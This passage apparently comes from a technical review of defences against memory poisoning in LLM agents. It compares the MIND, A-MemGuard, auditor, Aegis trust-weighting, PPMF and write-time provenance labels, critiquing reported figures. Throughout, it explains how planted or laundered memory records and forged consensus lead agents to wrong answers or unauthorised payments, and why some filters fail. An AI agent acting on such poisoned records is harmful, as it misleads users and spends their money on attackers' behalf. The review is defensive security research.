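5. The software saves the rejected path as a "lesson". If a later plan resembles a lesson, the agent has to revise the plan before acting.

In the phishing case, only the planted memory leads to a path that favours the attacker's email. If each step is a separate call, screening five memories takes 16 calls, which would explain why A-MemGuard is so slow in Liu and colleagues' tests.

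The judge is hard to replace with a method that uses less compute. Wei and colleagues measured the distance between embeddings of the paths instead, and the attack on a hospital agent still succeeded at least 72% of the time at every threshold they tried.

### Results averaged over four models

The table gives averages calculated from Liu and colleagues' results for each model. All figures are percentages except the times. The table leaves out the AV Filter, which they could run on only two of the models. ASR-r is the share of retrievals that returned poison, and ASR-a is the share of those in which the poison influenced the agent. ISR, as before, is the share of attack attempts that got a record into memory.

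| Defence | StrategyQA, ASR-r | StrategyQA, ASR-a | StrategyQA, wrong answers | StrategyQA, seconds per task | MMLU, ISR | MMLU, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 72.8 | 55.9 | 23.1 | 49.7 | 30.9 |
| Perplexity | 36.1 | 67.6 | 31.8 | 22.3 | 50.7 | 28.6 |
| Small classifier | 46.1 | 76.8 | 31.6 | 22.2 | 46.5 | 29.0 |
| Auditor | 33.1 | 40.5 | 42.1 | 29.1 | 1.2 | 22.5 |
| A-MemGuard | 30.5 | 61.2 | 31.6 | 78.1 | 15.2 | 23.2 |
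| Sequential monitor | 45.6 | 73.8 | 33.5 | 32.2 | 0.5 | 22.1 |
| MIND | 19.6 | 33.9 | 31.3 | 23.1 | 4.3 | 20.4 |

Perplexity detection and the small classifier did almost nothing to keep MINJA's records out of memory. MIND reduced ISR from 49.7% to 4.3%, but the auditor reduced it to 1.2% and the sequential monitor to 0.5%.

The auditor's result is a problem for the paper's main argument. Liu and colleagues write that record-level analysis may fail to reject memories that arrive through legitimate channels, but the auditor, a record-level check, rejected almost all of them. The attacks may have been too easy to detect to support the argument. In the paper's examples, poisoned records contain explicit instructions to give a wrong or empty answer, which a language model can recognise without tracking the agent's behaviour. Records that simply stated something false would have been a harder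 test.

MINJA works through the user's messages, which the monitor reads. AgentPoison's records are already in the store, where the monitor can't read them, so its results against this attack on StrategyQA are close to those with no defence.

The ISR average hides very large differences between models.

| Defence | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 77.0% | 27.0% | 3.1% |
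| Perplexity | 87.8% | 75.6% | 35.4% | 3.9% |
| Small classifier | 83.8% | 68.9% | 30.6% | 2.7% |
| AV Filter | – | – | 10.0% | 1.1% |
| A-MemGuard | 30.6% | 20.6% | 8.9% | 0.8% |
| Auditor | 3.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Sequential monitor | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| MIND | 0.3% | 10.4% | 6.4% | 0.2% |

Qwen3-8B stored almost none of the attacks even without a defence, so its results are little help in identifying the best defence. MIND clearly beat the auditor on DeepSeek-V4, whose runs also supplied MIND's training data, but clearly lost to it on GPT-4o-mini and Llama.

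The defences may not have had equal opportunities to lower ISR either. Liu and colleagues say that on MMLU they also used MIND to screen records before storage. They describe the auditor, A-MemGuard and the lightweight filters only as checks on retrieved records, and it isn't clear whether these also screened records before storage.

The evidence for MIND is stronger on StrategyQA, though this is also the test that most resembles MIND's training. Multiplying ASR-r by ASR-a for each model gives the share of retrievals in which poison both came through and influenced the agent. Averaged across models, that share was 34% with no defence, 35% with the small classifier, 24% with perplexity detection, 19% with A-MemGuard, 16% with the auditor and 7.5% with MIND.

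### What "ASR-t" counts

The columns for wrong answers report ASR-t, the attack success rate for the whole task, which Liu and colleagues define as the share of questions the agent answered incorrectly for any reason. A wrong answer therefore counts as a successful attack even if the agent never saw any poison. The paper's accuracy table confirms this, since undefended GPT-4o-mini and Llama average 61.5% accuracy on MMLU and their average ASR-t is exactly the remaining 38.5%.

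On StrategyQA, the defences barely differ on this measure, with five of the six in the table between 31.3% and 33.5%. The small classifier left as much poison in place as no defence, yet wrong answers fell from 55.9% to 31.6%. Removing poison can't have caused that drop, and the paper doesn't explain it.

One of the paper's examples suggests that StrategyQA is also a poor test of whether a defence keeps useful memories. The agent was asked whether the US Capitol is near the White House. With MIND running, its searches returned records about body hair, sex and gender, and a fried onion dish. The agent decided that its search was broken and answered correctly from general knowledge, so a defence that deleted the entire memory would have done as well. The agent also mentioned a rule about reversing its answer in its reasoning, so part of the attack had apparently reached it.

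MIND had the fewest wrong answers on MMLU, but its lead is small. In the accuracy table for GPT-4o-mini and Llama, MIND scores 73.5% and the sequential monitor 71.7%. Most of the table's entries are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that each of the nine attack set-ups used only about ten questions, run three times on each model. If so, MIND's lead is about ten answers out of 540.

### The AV Filter on agent memory

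The next table sets the AV Filter's results on Llama and Qwen beside the undefended ones.

| | Llama, no filter | Llama, AV Filter | Qwen, no filter | Qwen, AV Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, ASR-r | 42.8% | 52.5% | 47.3% | 43.0% |
| StrategyQA, ASR-a | 72.1% | 82.0% | 75.1% | 76.7% |
| StrategyQA, seconds | 16.8 | 46.1 | 16.1 | 37.6 |
| MMLU, ISR | 27.0% | 10.0% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| MMLU, seconds | 18.9 | 52.7 | 71.4 | 117.4 |

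On Llama, the filter cut the number of MINJA records entering memory by almost two thirds, more than any other lightweight filter. But poisoned records appeared in more StrategyQA retrievals than before, and they influenced the agent more often when retrieved.

A filter that only removes records might still increase the amount of poison, because an agent that loses a useful record may search again and retrieve the poison a second time. The difference may also be noise. The sequential monitor never touches retrieved memories, yet with it running, ASR-r rose by 9 points on Llama and fell by 6.5 on Qwen. Changes of that size evidently happen without memory filtering, so the AV Filter's results on StrategyQA are consistent with no effect. The reduction from perplexity detection is more likely to be real, because it was between 8 and 13 points on all four models.

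The filter may also have removed useful records, which can easily happen when a search returns only five. Liu and colleagues don't report how many harmless records it removed or what threshold they used. The firmest result is that the filter more than doubled the time per task on StrategyQA with both models.

### When the poisoned records are the majority

A-MemGuard assumes that most of the records it compares are clean. Wei and colleagues supported the idea by extracting relations between entities from harmless and malicious interactions and counting how many occurred in both. The overlap averaged less than 1%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two sets of harmless interactions might also share few relations, and the paper gives no figure for that.

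When the assumption holds, retrieving more records helps. In one test with a hospital agent, Wei and colleagues raised the number of records from two to eight, and the attack's end-to-end success fell from 42% to 4%. Without such a defence, the same change can help the attacker, as Sunil and colleagues found with MINJA. Checking each additional record also takes more model calls.

When the assumption fails, the attacker may control the consensus. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that fills the store with forged records that agree with one another. According to the paper, A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant few records but fails against this one, because it judges genuine records against the forged ones.

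A comparison check also needs at least two records, so when Pan and colleagues adapted A-MemGuard for their MemForm benchmark, they had to skip the check whenever the agent had only one record to learn from.

Harmless records can disagree even when most records are clean. In the MAFIA study, Chen and colleagues ran A-MemGuard on a hospital agent under their query-only attack. A-MemGuard flagged 75.6% of the poisoned records that the search returned, but its false positive rate was 44.9%. Records about different patients often lead to different conclusions, and a method that looks for outliers can easily mistake these differences for an attack.

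### The same defences in other papers

Wei and colleagues introduced both A-MemGuard and the auditor used in these comparisons, and tested both against MINJA on MMLU. With GPT-4o-mini, the auditor reduced attack success from 66.7% to 56.7%, while A-MemGuard reduced it to 25.6%. Liu and colleagues found that the auditor did better than A-MemGuard on ISR. The two papers measured different stages of the attack, but a filter that lets almost nothing into memory should also prevent most of the harm, so the set-ups must have differed in some important way.

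In a paper on a defence called DREAM, Liu and colleagues (a different Liu) tested the same four defences against MINJA with newer models, and their results differed from those of both earlier teams. The table shows attack success over the whole series of attack messages. The first four rows are for a hospital agent.

| Data and model | None | Perplexity | Small classifier | Auditor | A-MemGuard |
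|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, GPT-5.4-mini | 90.7% | 70.3% | 65.2% | 72.7% | 14.4% |
| eICU, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.5% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3.2% |
| MIMIC-III, GPT-5.4-mini | 63.4% | 59.4% | 7.2% | 65.3% | 0% |
| MIMIC-III, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.7% | 6.7% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| StrategyQA, GPT-5.4-mini | 90.8% | 59.3% | 31.1% | 0% | 68.6% |
| StrategyQA, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6% | 93.0% | 26.5% | 20.8% | 0% |

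The auditor's results range from 0% to 100%. The small classifier, which was nearly useless in the MIND tests, reduced attack success in all six rows, while perplexity detection apparently increased it in two. Some of this variation must be due to the models and the data, but differences this large also suggest small samples or unstable set-ups, so a single row is not enough evidence for choosing a defence.

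The auditor looks better in the DriftGuard tests, where Pan and colleagues used three other attacks on three benchmarks. It cut attack success by between 53% and 82%, though A-MemGuard did slightly better in all nine combinations of attack and benchmark. So a language model that inspects single records often helps a good deal, but the auditor's 1.2% in the MIND tests is near the best result reported for it.

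Running times are also inconsistent across tests. In the StrategyQA tests by MIND's developers, A-MemGuard added 55 seconds to the average task and the auditor added 6. In the DriftGuard tests, A-MemGuard added 6.2 seconds and the auditor 8.5. The DREAM paper's percentages imply that ten questions took about 433 seconds with perplexity detection, 380 with A-MemGuard and 214 with the auditor. Perplexity detection was therefore the slowest of the three there, although it should need the least computation.

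MIND's speed advantage isn't consistent either. On StrategyQA it was 20.6% faster than the auditor on average, but nearly all of the difference came from DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-4o-mini. On Llama the auditor was about 2 seconds faster. With DeepSeek-V4, a task took 42 seconds undefended and 34 with MIND, even though adding a defence should increase computation. The agent may have taken fewer steps, or the provider's servers may have responded faster that day.

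All four papers present a new defence, and in each of them the new defence comes out best overall.

### Training on the attack, and the cost to harmless tasks

MIND's training gave it an advantage over the perplexity filter and the small classifier, separate from its use of turns and hidden states. Liu and colleagues trained it on labelled examples of AgentPoison attacks, some of them on StrategyQA, and then tested it against AgentPoison attacks on StrategyQA with different trigger phrases. The perplexity filter had no training on attacks. The small classifier in Wei and colleagues' tests was trained on prompts about dangerous topics, cut to 25 tokens each. If Liu and colleagues' version was trained similarly, its training data included no poisoned memories. A DistilBERT classifier trained on MIND's examples would have made the comparison fairer.

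The MMLU results show that MIND can work on an attack and a task absent from its training. However, Liu and colleagues used a decision threshold of 0.8 on StrategyQA and 0.58 on MMLU. They say they chose their settings by performance on validation data, but the validation data they describe contain no MMLU questions. A developer facing an unknown attack would have to pick one threshold in advance.

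The choice of reader also matters. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, poison came through in 26.2% of retrievals when Llama was the reader and 33.2% when Qwen was. Qwen's rate is hardly better than the 34.1% for plain perplexity detection, although the poison that got past MIND influenced the agent less often. A company that uses a closed model can run MIND only alongside an open model whose hidden states it can read. Liu and colleagues tested readers of up to roughly 8 billion parameters.

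The paper reports no false positive rate for any defence and no accuracy without an attack, so its statement that MIND preserves accuracy rests on runs under attack. Qwen on MMLU comes closest to a clean test, because it stored only 3.1% of the attacks. It got 17.7% of the questions wrong with no defence, and 21.1% wrong with MIND. The other defences ranged from 18.9% with perplexity detection to 21.6% with the sequential monitor. These differences are small enough to be chance, but the error rate was higher with all seven defences than with none.

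Wei and colleagues measured accuracy on harmless questions. Their hospital agent's accuracy, averaged over two models and two search methods, was 68% with no defence, 62% with A-MemGuard, 57% with perplexity detection, 54% with the auditor and 25% with the small classifier. On StrategyQA, the same classifier did not reduce the agent's accuracy. Database code and patient numbers are very different from the short prompts the classifier was trained on, so it probably rejected many of the records the hospital agent needed.

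Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that no existing defence offers a limit on false positives that still holds after a developer switches to another language model. A developer who adopted MIND would have to measure its false-positive rate on the agent's own records, and again after each change of reader or threshold.

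## Judging records by their source: provenance weights and permissions

A false record often can't be identified from its wording, but when the software saves a record, it can usually note its provenance, such as the user, a tool or a web page. Without having to judge whether the text is true, a developer can then rank records from less trusted sources lower in searches, or let the agent read them but not act on them.

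### A trust term in the search score

Aegis, whose content screening let through all 360 false statements, also ranks records by source, and Karunanidhi tested this part too. Aegis gives each record a trust level based on its channel. The user's messages count as internal, while web pages, tool outputs and messages from other agents count as untrusted. A writer can claim a lower level than its own but never a higher one. The search then scores each record m against the question q:

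score(m) = w_s · sim(q, m) + w_t · τ(m) + other terms.

Here sim is embedding similarity, and τ is a trust value of 0 for untrusted records and 0.7 for internal ones. The weights w_s and w_t set how much similarity and trust count. The other terms include the record's age and how useful it has been.

If the other terms are equal, a planted untrusted record outranks a genuine internal one when w_s times its similarity advantage is greater than w_t × 0.7. In other words, it needs

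similarity advantage > 0.7 · w_t / w_s.

The default weights are w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, so the margin is 0.175. The planted records reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32 over the genuine evidence, so the trust term was too weak to offset this advantage. Accuracy under attack was 31.7% with source ranking and 30.0% without it, a difference of two questions out of 120.

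Karunanidhi then raised w_t to 0.35 and lowered w_s to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544. A planted record came first for 2% of questions, down from 87% at the default weights. Accuracy rose to 47.5% but remained below the 85.0% measured before the attack.

An example with invented similarities shows what the stronger weight does.

| Record | Similarity | Trust value | Score, default weights | Score, stronger weights |
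|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine answer, from the user | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
| Planted answer, from a web page | 0.82 | 0 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
| Irrelevant remark, from the user | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.255 | 0.358 |
| Genuine answer, from a web page | 0.50 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.225 |

With the stronger weights, the user's genuine answer ranks above the planted one. But the planted answer still ranks above the irrelevant remark, while the genuine answer from a web page falls below that remark.

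Even with the stronger weight, an average of about 1.3 of the 15 retrieved records were still planted ones written to match the question. Karunanidhi describes this weight as a hard exclusion of untrusted records, because an untrusted record would need a similarity above 1 to outrank an internal record that scores about 0.5. But to be retrieved, a record only has to beat the fifteenth-best competitor.

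### When the needed evidence is untrusted

In that test, Aegis labelled the planted records untrusted and everything else internal, so the labels perfectly separated the poisoned records from the rest. Karunanidhi built two more collections to test what happens when the labels don't separate them perfectly.

| What carries the untrusted label | Accuracy, no source ranking | Accuracy, stronger weight |
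|---|---|---|
| Only the planted records | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| The planted records and 18.7% of the collection that is harmless and irrelevant | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The genuine records that contain the answers, with no attack | 85.8% | 4.2% |

In the second collection, about 94% of the untrusted records were harmless, and the defence still worked. Karunanidhi calls the 70.0% accuracy an upper bound, because the harmless untrusted records contained no answers and removing them could only help. This may not fully explain why accuracy was so much higher than the 47.5% in the first test. The agent scored 85.0% with all the irrelevant records present, so they can't have been very distracting by themselves.

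In the third collection, the search returned none of the needed evidence for any of the 120 questions. The agent got five right, compared with 103 without source ranking. It abstained in 96.2% of its answers.

Many real agents get some of their evidence from untrusted sources, though few would get all of it there. Karunanidhi estimates that if 10% of the evidence is untrusted, the agent fails to answer about 10% of the questions it could otherwise have answered. An agent that researches suppliers on the web could fail on far more. Bhowmik's study of the drawbacks of defences couldn't measure this loss, because every message in its test conversations counted as the user's, so its source check never blocked anything.

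### A cap on untrusted records

Karunanidhi concludes that no single weight works, because one large enough to stop a well-matched false record also removes genuine records from the same kind of source. The proposed alternative is to limit the share of retrieved records that come from untrusted sources. For example, an agent that reads 15 records might take up to three from untrusted sources, however they score against the user's own records. Genuine evidence from a web page could then still reach the model.

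Nobody has tested this, and the effect would depend on the size of the cap. Without source ranking, the attack put three planted records among the 15, so a cap of three would have changed nothing. A cap of one would still have admitted one planted record per question, and nobody knows how much less damage one does than three.

The cap also doesn't guarantee a place for genuine evidence, although Karunanidhi suggests it does. Untrusted records still compete for the reserved places, and planted records tend to get them because the attacker wrote them to match the question. So the cap should work best when there is no attack, or when the user's own records contain the answer.

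### Limiting how far a source can change a belief

A memory system can also use trust after the search, to choose among conflicting statements. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes Nous, a system that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a team uses. Each new report changes these probabilities according to the report's reliability, r.

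Singh first had a language model estimate r from the wording, so that "I think" lowered it and "confirmed" raised it. False statements phrased with confidence got an average reliability of 0.96. An attacker chooses the wording, so Singh added a ceiling based on the source:

r = min(trust in the source, confidence of the wording).

A confident statement from a web page with a trust of 0.2 now gets a weight of 0.2. In a simulation, four trusted reports established a fact, and an attacker then sent up to 50 false reports from such a source. The attack never succeeded against this weighting. With 50 false reports, it always succeeded when the system accepted the latest, most frequent or most confidently worded report.

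The odds calculation shows why volume didn't help. If a fact has two possible values, a report from a source with reliability r multiplies the odds of the reported value by r/(1 − r). At r = 0.2 the factor is 0.25, so every false report makes the false value less likely. At r = 0.6 the factor is 1.5, and 22 false reports would outweigh four reports from sources with a reliability of 0.9. This fits Singh's finding that the defence holds at any volume when trust is 0.5 or less and fails above about 0.55.

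By the same arithmetic, a correct update from a source with a trust of 0.3 counts as evidence against itself. When Singh sent true corrections through such a source, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the worst case. Nous therefore has much the same problem as the stronger weight in Aegis.

Singh assigned the trust values by hand. When the false reports came through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's text, the attack succeeded every time, unless the reports kept the low trust of their original source. Singh simulated that exception but didn't build the source tracking it requires.

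### Summaries that turn a web page into the user's habit

Agents lose track of sources when they summarise. Suppose an agent reads a web page that recommends renewing a museum membership through a certain site. Its summary says that memberships are renewed through that site, so the page's recommendation now looks like the user's habit. Xu and colleagues call this memory provenance laundering. The summary may contain no suspicious words, but it still names the site, so the agent can act on it.

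Zhan and Guo (2026) found the same problem in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, which combined seven ways of condensing memories with seven language models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some stored memories implied more authority than their source had. When agents acted on such memories without any source data, they took an unauthorised action 50.3% of the time on average.

Xu and colleagues propose a rule that a summary may preserve information but may not raise its authority. For a claim q in a memory m,

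authority(q, m) ≤ the lowest authority among the sources that support q.

A defence called the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF) applies the rule with six trust levels. From lowest to highest, they are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. The platform stores each record's level in a separate field that the model can't edit, so including the words "confirmed by the user" in a web page doesn't raise the record's level.

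Before the agent uses a tool, PPMF finds the memories that support the action and takes the lowest trust level among them. It then compares that level with the risk:

| Action | Lowest trust level allowed |
|---|---|
| Read or search | External |
| Open a saved workflow or go to an account | User history |
| Send, post or delete something | User-confirmed |
| Pay or book | User-confirmed |
| Change a password or secret | User-confirmed |

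The agent in the example could mention the membership site but couldn't pay there until the user confirmed that payment. PPMF finds the supporting memories by matching details such as account numbers and addresses. If the match is unclear, it counts every retrieved memory as support, so one untrusted record is enough to block a payment.

### Results against content filtering

Xu and colleagues compared PPMF with a content filter that blocks memories containing things like web addresses or words about payment and deletion. Each cell below gives the share of attacks that led to an unauthorised action, then the share of harmless tasks that the defence blocked. The adapted cases use indirect wording. In the web test, an attack counted only if it changed something on a local server, for example by placing an order.

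| Defence | Invented cases | Adapted cases | Web test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% / 0% | 93.3% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Content filter | 20.0% / 50% | 93.3% / 0% | 30.0% / 100% |
| Permission check without source data | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| PPMF | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The content filter either missed nearly all the attacks or blocked many harmless tasks. This is unsurprising, because a legitimate purchase also involves a web address and a payment. The filter was a simple list of patterns, and a language-model judge might have done better. There were also only 12 harmless tasks in each of the first two sets and five in the web test.

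PPMF's perfect scores are limited evidence, because every harmless high-risk task came with a recorded confirmation, no attack did, and PPMF checks for that record. The test shows that the software applies its rule correctly, but it doesn't measure how often real users would have to give confirmation. On another set of tasks, the undefended agent completed 1 of 24 harmless tasks, while the agent with PPMF completed all 24. A permission check can't make an agent more capable, so the two conditions must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how the model wrote the memories.

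The tests with damaged data, which used 726 cases based on recorded agent runs, are more useful. When 20% of the source labels were missing, no attack succeeded, but PPMF blocked 18.6% of harmless tasks. It also blocked 20.6% of harmless tasks when the search returned ten memories from a store with 20 distracting ones, because it often failed to retrieve the confirmation. Raising the limit to 20 memories cut this rate to 1.0%. False labels did more harm than missing ones. 8.8% of attacks succeeded when 10% of confirmations were forged, and 11.2% succeeded when 10% of risky actions were labelled as harmless reading.

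The source label has to be data that the software enforces, because naming the source in the summary's text is not enough. When Xu and colleagues had a model name the source in its summaries but left out the permission check, attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time with one small model and 100% with another, which was no improvement over ordinary summaries.

*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) compared nine coding agents that summarise long conversations. Five merge all messages into one text before summarising, and they recorded an outsider's text as the user's in 87% to 100% of tests. The other four keep each message's sender in a separate field and never made this error. For agents that merge the text, Dabirsiaghi tested a check that compares the summary's claims about the user with the user's real messages. It caught 77% of the false claims and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate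 content.

### Why the label has to come from the channel

Louck argues in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* that an attacker can manipulate both a record's text and the records it was based on, so neither is a reliable way to work out its source later. The agent's paraphrase can lose the link to the original page, a trusted tool may repeat what an attacker wrote, and several untrusted records may agree with each other and so look like independent confirmation.

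Louck's defence fixes a record's authority when the software stores it, based only on the channel the record came through. Anything derived from an untrusted record is also untrusted, including the output of a trusted tool that received the record as input. The agent may act on an untrusted value, such as an account number, only if two independent trusted sources support it or the user approves that specific action.

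Louck supports this with three results about a simplified memory. A check based on text or derivation can always be defeated by some sequence of steps, memory is unsafe without a label fixed at write time, and the full set of rules is safe. The results depend on several assumptions:

- The software identifies every channel correctly and labels each record by its channel.
- The attacker can't forge a label, break the encryption or approve actions as the user.
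- The trusted sources that support a value are really independent.
- The memory has three slots and at most two sessions, and an untrusted value needs two supporters.

A program checked all 3,270 states that this small memory can reach under the full rules. Louck also argues that the safety result holds for larger memories, but part of that argument was worked out by hand. The result about text checks shows only that some rewritten record gets through, not how many a good filter would catch.

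Tests on eight language models give some idea of that. The table shows how often the agent took the attacker's action.

| Defence | Direct attack | Attack with a disguised source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the text | 0% | 68% |
| Tracking what each record came from | 0% | 47% |
| Fixing the source at write time | 0% | 0% |

In a separate test, Louck had a language model score records for malice and varied the threshold. With the threshold loose enough to allow every legitimate action, 25.9% of the disguised attacks succeeded. Any threshold strict enough to stop all the attacks also blocked every legitimate action.

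The tracking defence in the table is Louck's own version of the approach in *MemLineage* (2026), which reports no successful attacks on its own three test sets. Louck's version trusts a record when it can't establish where the record came from. When it refused such records instead, it stopped attacks through the agent's summaries, but 74% of attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded. This change also made it block every legitimate action whose source was unclear.

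Fixing a record's source at write time also adds work for the user, who has to approve the action if fewer than two trusted sources support a value from outside. Louck didn't measure how often this would happen in real use, and a user who sees many such requests may start approving them without reading them.

### A bound on what text can reveal

Karunanidhi argued that a filter can't tell a false number of playlists from a true one by reading it. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove a more general version for software that decides which actions to allow. Let p_L be the chance that it accepts a value from a legitimate record and p_A the chance that it accepts one from an attacker's record. If it has only the text to go on, then

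p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between legitimate and forged texts, which is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance for payment notices is 0.1, software that accepts 95% of genuine notices must also accept at least 85% of forged ones. The bound still allows software to catch injected commands, because few legitimate records contain anything similar.

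Fei and colleagues studied summaries within a session, but the bound applies to any check that has only text. In all 1,108 automatic summaries they recorded in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the software placed the summary where the user's message normally goes. A program that reads that position to decide what the user has permitted may then treat an outsider's text as the user's wishes. In one test, the user had named an account for the rent, and a notice gave a different one. Permissions based on the summary allowed payment to the notice's account in 91% of cases with one model and 59% with another, while permissions based on the user's original words never allowed it.

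The proposed fix lets the agent read the summary but bases permissions only on the user's own messages, which the software authenticates on arrival and copies unchanged. No attack succeeded in 40 trials. The fix doesn't help if the user tells the agent only to follow the payment instructions in a notice. Security then depends on whether the software can authenticate the notice's sender.

### When the trusted source is wrong

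Rules that judge a record by its source can accept one that is authentic but no longer true. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on keeping shared memories up to date, gives the example of a booking confirmation that remains authentic after someone has cancelled the booking. An agent that relies on it will send the traveller to a hotel where they no longer have a room.

An attacker can also take control of a trusted source. Louck simulated this by having compromised sources support a false value. One compromised source was not enough, because the rule requires two supporting sources. With two independent compromised sources, the attack succeeded 67% of the time. Requiring three supporting sources brought that back to 0%, but with each additional source required, the user has to approve more legitimate actions by hand.

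An agent can introduce errors into its own memory even when no attacker is involved. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes agents that keep notes on who may do what as permissions change, and whose notes can list a permission that nobody granted. A fix for one cause of such errors could be useless or harmful for another.

Channel-based labels also attribute everything in a user's messages to that user. Fei and colleagues say this includes pasted text, so a paragraph copied from a malicious page would get the user's full authority. In a shared memory like the one MINJA exploits, the attacker is a user, so the label would have to identify which user wrote the record.

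Permission rules mostly control an agent's actions, not its answers. Louck acknowledges that untrusted records can still bias what the agent says, so an agent with this defence could tell someone they have 15 playlists instead of 20. It would refuse to send money to an account number it had found only on a web page, but it would send money to one the user had mistyped.
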